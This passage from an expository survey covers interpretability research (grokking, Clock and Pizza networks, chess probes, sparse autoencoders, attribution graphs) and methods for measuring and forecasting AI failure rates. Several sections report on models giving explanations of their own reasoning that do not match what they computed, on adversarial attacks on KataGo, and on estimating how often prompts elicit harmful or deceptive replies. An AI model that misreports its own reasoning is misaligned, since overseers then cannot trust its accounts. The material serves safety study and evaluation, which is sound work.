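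They checked the explanation by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much larger, but removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the parts that belonged to the five, the error fell by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the error by only 3 per cent and did not affect accuracy. Finally, they blocked the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies) through which the method should reach the output. The network's loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

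Testing the network is enough to predict its answers, since it gets nearly every sum right. The explanation also predicts how altered versions of the network will behave. These predictions are hard to dismiss as after-the-fact storytelling, because most ways of describing the weights would not distinguish the five frequencies the network needs from the dozens it can do without.

Looking inside the network also shows what happened before the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues took versions of the network saved during training and measured how well each would do using only the five final frequencies. This measure began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before the ordinary test score did. The network had been building the general method while still relying on memorised answers, and the test score jumped as training removed the memorised part. But nobody could have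 used this measure as a warning the first time the network was trained, because it depends on knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. The researchers acknowledge they could not predict when the jump would come.

A later explanation of grokking did lead to new predictions. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that training favours whichever method gets confident answers from smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, while a general method needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. The two methods should therefore need equally large weights at some critical number of examples. The researchers predicted that a network that had already learned the general method would lose it if they continued training on fewer examples than this. They also predicted that a network trained on about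 the critical number might only partly learn to generalise. They observed both effects in their experiments.

### The clock and the pizza

A second network can solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add numbers modulo 59. The first, a standard transformer, used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. In the second, they fixed the attention so that it always weighted the two numbers equally. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it used a new method, the Pizza.

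The Pizza method finds the point midway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On a clock face, with angles measured clockwise from 12, the point midway between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°. Twice 15° is 30°, the position of 1, which is the right answer. The distance of the midpoint from the centre affects the score, which for each circle is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

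The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first is new. On the clock face, the first factor is 0.97 for 1 + 2, whose midpoint is close to the rim, but only 0.26 for 10 + 3 and zero for 1 + 7. Because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a network with only this circle could not distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although their answers differ.

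The two explanations therefore imply different results when a network is damaged. If someone removes all but one circle, a Pizza network should fail when the two numbers differ by particular amounts, while a Clock network's accuracy should not depend on the difference. For one circle that Zhong and colleagues found, with k equal to 17, the formula implies that the worst pairs are those that differ by 26 or 33, where the first factor is below 0.03. When the researchers isolated single circles, the Pizza network's accuracy did drop to zero at particular differences, and the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza network was right 32.8 per cent of the time with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because each circle works for some of the pairs on which the others fail. The Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

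Once the researchers had isolated a circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula accounted for 75 per cent. The theory of the Clock network was less complete. With one circle left, the Clock network's scores varied with the sum of the two numbers, which the researchers had not expected and could explain only with a conjecture.

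Both networks solved the task, so ordinary tests would not have revealed that they worked differently. Someone who understood the first and assumed the second worked the same way would have wrongly predicted where the second would fail when damaged. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither method, and others that ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel. Small changes in the design or the starting weights could change the method. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), how training leads to one method or the other is an open problem.

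### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Nobody has reverse-engineered a chess network as thoroughly, but researchers can test whether one contains particular concepts. McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero using *probes*. A probe is a small, separate formula that uses the numbers inside the network to predict something about a position, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. If a simple probe succeeds, the network contains that information in an accessible form.

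AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of each concept with ordinary chess software. Some of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, and the researchers wrote 116 more themselves. For each concept, they trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. The probes were weighted sums, and the training pushed them to use as few of the 16,384 numbers as possible. For concepts with a range of values, they measured success by

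r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where *c* is the true value for a position, *ĉ* the probe's prediction and *c̄* the average value. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

After about 64,000 training steps, a probe halfway through the network could predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75, so its typical error was less than half the usual spread of the scores. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later layers. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead before any tree search begins. Other concepts were hard to find, especially some involving pawns. The network may lack them or store them in a form this kind of probe can't read.

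The probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors in 12 positions, where it was far too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function does not need to allow for such captures, because its search plays out exchanges of pieces before evaluating. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it helps if its network takes them into account. Someone who knew how the two searches worked could have guessed that the probe and Stockfish would disagree in positions like these.

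A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. A probe for rain could succeed by detecting umbrellas, and McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes may also have detected something that only accompanies the human concept. Testing whether the network uses a concept by altering the position is difficult, because changing one chess concept tends to change others. For example, if a threatened queen can't move without exposing its king to check, removing the threat also changes other facts about the position. The researchers could have altered the numbers inside the network instead, but they feared that this might put it in a state that never occurs in play and make its output meaningless. Their probes therefore support few predictions about which move AlphaZero will choose.

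### Learned look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It is a transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers tested it without Leela's tree search, on puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. Using a technique called *activation patching*, they replaced the numbers for one square with the numbers the network produced for that square in a slightly altered position, and measured how much this reduced the probability of the correct move.

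As expected, the squares involved in the immediate move were important. So was the square the network's side would move to next, after the opponent's reply. Damaging the numbers for that square made the network much less likely to find the right first move, while damaging those for most other squares had little effect. The researchers also found attention heads that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A probe they trained to predict the best move two turns ahead was right 92 per cent of the time. A similar probe on a network with random weights did much worse.

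The patching experiments give evidence that the information affects the choice of move, which McGrath and colleagues' probes could not do. An observer can also use the probe to predict, before either side moves, what the network's side is likely to play after the opponent's reply. But Jenner and colleagues chose positions with a single clear line of best play. Their results show that the network can look ahead, not how often it does so in ordinary positions.

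Diogo Cruz extended the work in 2025 and found signs that Leela's network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately), and that it considers more than one line. How much it did this varied greatly with the position. In the same year, Thomas Bush and colleagues found something similar in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Using probes, they could read the network's plan for where to push each box, and so predict its actions. When they altered the numbers that encoded the plan to represent a different route, the network often followed that route instead.

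### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

Probes can find only concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They compared the network's internal numbers along the line of play its search preferred with those along lines it rejected, and treated each direction that separated the two as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and then choose better moves in new positions that involved it. They also discarded candidates that seemed to be common in human games.

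Four leading grandmasters then tested the concepts. Each tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied the same positions with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Because the correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose, the grandmasters were in effect learning to predict a stronger player. They did not need its weights or a computer in the final test, although researchers with access to both had chosen what they would study. The experiment is too small to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Some of it may have come from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play, which they might have learned from studying any collection of its games.

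### Features in language models

It is harder to find concepts in a language model because single units rarely correspond to single ideas. The same unit may respond to legal language, Korean text and lists of ingredients. Many researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few items from a long list. If x is the set of numbers that the model computes for some text, the autoencoder looks for

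x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where each *a* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and nearly all the *z*s are zero for any one text. Researchers then read texts for which a feature is active and try to name it. One feature might be active for texts about jazz, another for questions about trigonometry.

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, so two people who use the same method on the same model can get different lists. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured the difference on one of Google's embedding models, which turns a text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. They trained two autoencoders with different seeds at each of three sizes, and paired up features whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1. For random directions in a space this large, it is typically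 about 0.02.)

| Features in each autoencoder | Features with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matching features falls as the list of features grows, but their number rises. Peng and colleagues argue that real, stable features exist and that autoencoders find the most common ones first. If so, a feature that appears in a small autoencoder should also appear in every larger one. This prediction contradicted a widespread belief that broad features split into ever narrower ones as the list grows. Of the 4,096 features in the smallest autoencoder they tested, 72.6 per cent had a match in each of five larger ones, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Some features in the smallest autoencoder were mixtures. One was active for the word "transform", for electrical transformers and for the Transformers films,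 each of which had its own feature in the largest autoencoder.

These results come from an embedding model, with only one pair of autoencoders at each size. In a similar comparison on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) found that only 30 per cent of features matched between seeds when each list had 131,000 features. The predictions that Peng and colleagues confirmed also concern the autoencoders themselves. An embedding model writes no replies, so the experiment couldn't show whether knowing the features helps predict what a chatbot will say. If nearly half the features in a list depend on the autoencoder's seed, anyone who bases a prediction on one should at least check that a second run with a different seed also finds it.

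### Tracing a single answer

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how features combine to produce an answer and applied it to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a substitute built from features that people could often name, and used it in place of part of the model. They then drew diagrams, called *attribution graphs*, of how the features affected each other for a particular prompt.

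To complete one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, the model appeared to activate features for Texas first and then combine them with features for capitals to reach Austin. If so, replacing the Texas features with those for California should change the answer to Sacramento. The researchers made this replacement, and the answer changed as predicted. In another case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet and had features for "rabbit" active before it began the second line, which ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

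Each graph explains one answer to one prompt. The graph for Dallas gives some reason to expect that the model would handle a question about Chicago the same way, but someone would have to check. The researchers selected cases in which the method worked, and they cautioned that even there it captured only a small part of what the model computed. The graphs also did not explain how the model arrived at its attention patterns, so if the important step is choosing which earlier words to use, the graph may not show it.

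The method also showed that the model's description of how it adds did not match what it did. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum by one route, worked out the last digit by another, and combined the results. When asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits in each column and carrying the 1. Someone who believed this description would misjudge which sums the model was likely to get wrong.

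### Whether explanations help people predict

An explanation may help the researchers who found it predict a system, even if it helps nobody else. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations help other people by showing them some of a program's decisions, with or without explanations, and asking them to predict further ones. The programs classified film reviews and predicted people's incomes. The study covered five kinds of explanation, such as a list of the words or facts that had counted most towards a decision. Few clearly helped, though one improved people's predictions of the income program's decisions, and another helped people predict how a decision would change if the input changed slightly. People's ratings of an explanation did not indicate whether it had helped them.

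Simpler systems are easier to predict, but seeing how a system works can make its mistakes harder to notice. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 participants, using formulas that estimated New York apartment prices. Participants who could see a short formula with only two inputs were better at predicting its estimates. But participants who could see a formula's workings were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them.

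Language models can write explanations of their own answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people predict a model's other answers. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it correctly answers that they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about its behaviour. The researchers generated many follow-up questions like this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that the explanations often led to wrong predictions. They also found that explanations that sounded more plausible were no more reliable.

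These studies tested short explanations on people who had little time to study them, and the first two used systems far simpler than a current chatbot. A specialist with Nanda's tools might do better. But the studies show that people can feel they understand an explanation when they don't, so the grandmasters' improvement on new positions is better evidence that they learned from AlphaZero than any opinion they might have given about its ideas.

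### Full and partial understanding

Researchers disagree about how much of a network people need to understand. Barez and colleagues distinguish six approaches, including an "ambitious" one that aims for a complete account of the mechanism and a "pragmatic" one that aims for useful results on particular tasks.

Supporters of the ambitious approach argue that two networks can behave identically in every test and still differ inside, as the Clock and Pizza networks did, and that the difference may matter once conditions change. A partial explanation might leave out the part that causes a rare failure. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make complete explanations easier by training small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. Few connections were left, so the researchers could isolate the handful that carried out a simple task. One group of connections tracked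 how deeply brackets were nested in computer code by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long stretch of text would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. Such networks are much less efficient to train and run than ordinary ones, and nobody has built one that approaches the ability of a leading commercial model.

Nanda, whose work on modular addition is among the best evidence that full explanations are possible, has since become a leading advocate of the pragmatic approach. He noted in his 2023 paper that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that its measures applied only to small networks on one task. In December 2025, the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for safety, measure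 progress on tasks with a clear result, and try simple methods first. Earlier that year, the team had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intentions in users' prompts. An ordinary probe did better, including on kinds of prompt missing from its training data.

The pragmatic approach is convincing when people know what they want to predict. A company that wants to detect requests for help with weapons can train a probe, count its errors and use it without knowing how the rest of the model works. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for serious failures that ordinary testing misses, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect explanations among the risks. A probe gives information only about the concept it was trained to detect. Before the ring attack on KataGo, a researcher might have probed its network for territory,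 threats and endangered stones, and found them all, with no reason to check how it judged a group of stones in a large ring.

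## Measuring and forecasting how often a system will fail

A developer who can't explain a network can still run it many times and count the failures. This works well for common failures. If a chatbot gets 50 of 1,000 test questions wrong, its true error rate on questions of that kind is probably between 3.8 and 6.5 per cent. Rare failures are harder to measure, because a system can get through a long test without failing and still fail many times once millions of people use it.

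### What a clean test establishes

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. As an upper bound on *p*, statisticians usually take the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. To claim that it is below one in a billion, they would need three billion trials without a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would take about 340 years to fly three billion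 hours, so test flights alone cannot establish that figure.

The bound is only an upper limit on the system's failure rate. A system that fails once in a million uses will pass a test of 3,000 trials 99.7 per cent of the time. If people then use it 100 million times, it will fail about 100 times. A hundred wrong drug doses would do far more harm than a hundred misspelt names.

If one trial in the 3,000 fails, the upper bound rises to about 0.16 per cent. A developer who repairs the fault can't go back to claiming 0.1 per cent without new trials, because the repaired system is a different one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. In their view, the evidence no longer applies when the model, its tools or its data change.

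The bound also assumes that people will use the system the way the testers did. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not indicate that it would lose to the adversary. Even without an adversary, users may raise subjects or use languages that the test left out.

The trials must be independent too. If a tester rewords 100 questions 30 times each, and every version of a question succeeds or fails together, the 3,000 trials provide only as much information as 100, and the upper bound is 3 per cent. Pan and colleagues show how much this can matter in a study of 479 occasions on which self-driving cars left autonomous mode on public roads in California from 2017 to 2019. They calculated rates per mile because the counts depend mostly on how far each company drove. If the events are treated as independent, the rate for Waymo's cars appears to have fallen by about 2.1 per cent a month, with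 a standard error of 1.1 points. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Allowing for this raises the standard error to 1.6 points, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

Multiplying the failure rates of a system's parts can greatly underestimate how often the whole system fails. Suppose one agent makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of tasks, and a second agent, which checks its work, misses 1 per cent of mistakes. If the two fail independently, a serious mistake gets through in one task in 10,000. But if both agents run on the same model, the checker may miss the mistakes that the first agent tends to make, and the true rate could be close to one in 100.

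### Consistency and calibration

Most tests of AI agents run each task once and report the share of successes. An agent that scores 80 per cent might always succeed on four-fifths of the tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have an 80 per cent chance of success on every task. In the first case, users can learn which tasks not to give the agent. In the second, nobody can predict which attempt will fail, and the chance that five attempts at one task all succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

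To tell such agents apart, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves airline customers, for example by changing bookings and issuing refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the others. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so for those models the remaining variation came from sources such as batch size.

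If an agent's success rate on a task is *p*, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Averaged over all the tasks, the score would be 1 for the first agent above and 0.36 for the second. Five runs give only a rough measurement. An agent that really succeeds half the time will sometimes get the same result in four or five runs by luck, so its average score will be 0.2 instead of 0.

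Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. A model that fails every time also gets the highest consistency score, so a high score does not always mean good performance. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Most handled simulated faults in their tools well, but many were sensitive to rewording of their instructions.

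Calibration improved much more. An agent is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it reports 80 per cent confidence. Recent models, Claude models in particular, were noticeably better calibrated than early ones. But an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence scores don't help identify the failures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent had reported more confidence in a task it completed than in one it failed. Recent models generally did better on this measure on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

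The researchers conclude that agents' abilities improved rapidly over two years but their reliability improved only slightly. They acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they ran each benchmark with a single agent program, and that other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. They also used a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules. They ran the agents at temperature zero, which may make them look more consistent than they are in practice, since developers sometimes need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy.

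### The cost of demanding reliability

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Skilled people do the tasks first, to show how long each one takes. METR then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

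In late 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes on the same tasks. Someone who wants the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time rather than half the time must therefore give it tasks about one-eleventh as long.

The curve assumes that the odds of success change by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. Extending it suggests that success on 95 per cent of tasks, or odds of 19 to 1, would require tasks of under two minutes, and 99 per cent would require tasks of about seven seconds. These figures are only illustrative, because the fit provides little information about such short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Even the 50 per cent horizon was uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

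Newer models have longer horizons, but a horizon is an average over tasks of the same length, so it doesn't show how consistent a model is on any one of them. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, and a model may have a very different horizon for other work.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

If a model always makes the same mistake on a question, someone who has seen it once can predict it exactly. If its mistakes vary from run to run, even a long record supports only a statistical prediction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error of several language models was of each kind. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

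error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance how much its individual answers differ from that average.

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. A model picks A in 60 runs out of 100 and B in 40. If we write A as (1, 0, 0, 0) and B as (0, 1, 0, 0), the average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). Its squared distance from the right answer is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which is the squared bias. The squared distance from the average is 0.32 for A and 0.72 for B, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. The total error is 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.80.

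Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Here it is 0.48/0.80, or 0.6. For a model that picked B every time, it would be 0. (Their main results use a version of the split based on logarithms of probabilities, but they report that the squared version gives similar results.)

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On the questions that led a model to reason longest, a larger share of its error came from variance. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could have explained this result. The researchers therefore also compared answers to the same question, splitting them into a half with longer reasoning and a half with shorter reasoning. Variance still made up a clearly larger share of the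 error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. They found the same pattern for the number of actions a model took in programming tasks.

This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes errors to vary, because a model may reason for longer on runs where it has already gone wrong. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

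Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of size on the share of error that came from variance depended on the difficulty of the question. The share fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or grew on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of their error even though their total error fell.

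Combining several answers reduces variance but not bias. In the example, averaging ten independent answers reduces the variance from 0.48 to 0.048, while the squared bias stays at 0.32. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini. But an agent usually can't repeat an action such as sending an email or deleting a file and average the results.

The researchers suggest that failures of future AI systems may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments give only modest support for this. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, which most of the open-ended work where a wrong goal would matter doesn't have. They also warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve.

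### Scaling laws

Developers also want to predict how a model will perform before they pay to train it. Their best tool is a *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computing used to train it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models fell roughly as a power of the number of weights *N*:

L(N) ∝ N^(−0.076)

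Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, if nothing else limits the model. On logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line, which developers can extend to models they haven't built. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power GPT-4 used.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) proposed a formula that also includes the number of training tokens *D*:

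L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

No model can get below the first term, because even a perfect predictor can't be certain of the next word. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling only the number of weights would reduce this by less than 1 per cent. The constants are uncertain. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from the original paper's graphs and got 1.82 for the first term and a much larger constant for the data term.

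Researchers can't tell from a forecast of a model's loss what the model will be able to do. Suppose a task requires a 50-token answer with every token correct. A model that gets each token right 90 per cent of the time completes the task 0.5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per token, it completes the task 60 per cent of the time. Slightly misjudging the accuracy per token therefore leads to a large error in the forecast for the task. The random seed used in training adds further uncertainty, since some models acquire a skill that others of the same size lack.

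Forecasts of particular abilities have a weaker record. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But on a test of judging whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend by answering almost perfectly. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published data on how scores on particular tasks change as models improve, and found that a simple scaling law fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases. Scores on some tasks jumped suddenly, scores on others fell, and changes in the experimental set-up could turn one pattern into another.

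### Expert forecasts

People can also forecast abilities by judgement, drawing on trends, research news and experience. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about future scores on several tests. By 2025, the institute could check four of these questions. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. In July 2025, two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3 per cent chance of doing this by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent.

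Four questions are a small sample, and rapid progress across the field would make forecasts too low on all of them at once. But in 2026 the institute compared more recent forecasts with benchmark results and concluded that its median expert was probably still substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to adjust its forecasts of test scores upwards. The comparison doesn't show whether experts also underestimate how quickly AI will change the economy or how often systems will misbehave.

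### Failures too rare to observe

Testers learn more about rare failures if they measure how likely each prompt is to cause one. Two prompts may both get harmless replies in testing, even if one produces a harmful reply once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for a prompt's chance of producing a harmful reply. For a particular reply, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token, without waiting for the reply to appear.

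Their forecast extends the trend among the most dangerous prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Based on a branch of statistics that deals with extremes, they assume that for large *n*

−log Q(n) ≈ C n^(−k)

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose that Q is 10⁻⁶ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in *n*. For one prompt in 10,000, Q is then 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 470, and for one in 100,000 it is about 1 in 60. A developer who had seen nothing worse than a 1 in 10,000 chance would have reason to expect trouble in a large release.

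Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models. Another language model wrote up to 100,000 prompts per topic, asking for instructions for making dangerous substances. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, they were that close 72 per cent of the time. Their forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

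The forecast depends heavily on ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can make it wrong, and a small sample may not reach the region where the formula holds. It also assumes that prompts in use will come from the same source as the test prompts, but real attackers change their prompts when one fails. Most of the experiments counted only one exact wording of a harmful reply. The researchers never checked a forecast more than about a thousand times larger than the test, so its accuracy for billions of prompts is unknown.

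*Importance sampling* is another way to measure how often a rare event happens. The tester makes the event more common, then corrects for the increase. Suppose a model fails only if a certain word appears in two particular places in the prompt, and each place has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it. The failure rate is one in a million. If the tester raises each chance to one half, a quarter of the trials fail. Failing prompts are now 250,000 times as common as they would normally be, so the tester counts each failure as 1/250,000. The estimated failure rate is then 0.25/250,000, or one in a million.

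In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often random prompts would make small models choose a particular token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best on average, but it works only if the tester can find some prompts that produce the token.

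Their other main method doesn't need an example of a prompt that produces the token. For thousands of ordinary prompts, it records the numbers inside the model just before the model chooses a token, and splits each set into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the token in question. With 65,536 prompts, there would be 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, and in a real network they often don't.

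Wu and Hilton use a cryptographic hash function to show why a method that doesn't search for inputs can still be useful. The function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output. But anyone can estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because its search found nothing, while recombining the parts tended to give too high an estimate. They propose reaching the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a 10 per cent chance given the one before. At each stage, the program keeps the cases closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and raises the threshold.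 The method works with the model's internal numbers instead of prompts, so its accuracy depends on how well the researchers have described which numbers normally occur.

Their method usually did better when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer a method that raises false alarms. These experiments used models with one to four layers, as Wu and Hilton's did, and counted only single tokens. Wu and Hilton also built their test prompts from tokens chosen independently of one another, unlike those in ordinary writing. Nobody has shown that these methods can estimate how often a large model will carry out a harmful multi-step plan.

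*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model's full replies to a single prompt are harmful. The researchers altered the model's internal numbers so that it gave harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt may be badly wrong for another that means the same thing.

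### Rehearsing a release

Developers who have a popular model can test its successor on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a conversation with the old model, remove everything after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. Over several releases, the researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations, after removing identifying details.

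The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving a user about the use of a tool. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although the method included a change they had made after the model's release. Most of the forecasts, including those they reconstructed for two earlier models, were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the method was right 84 per cent of the time about whether it would rise or fall.

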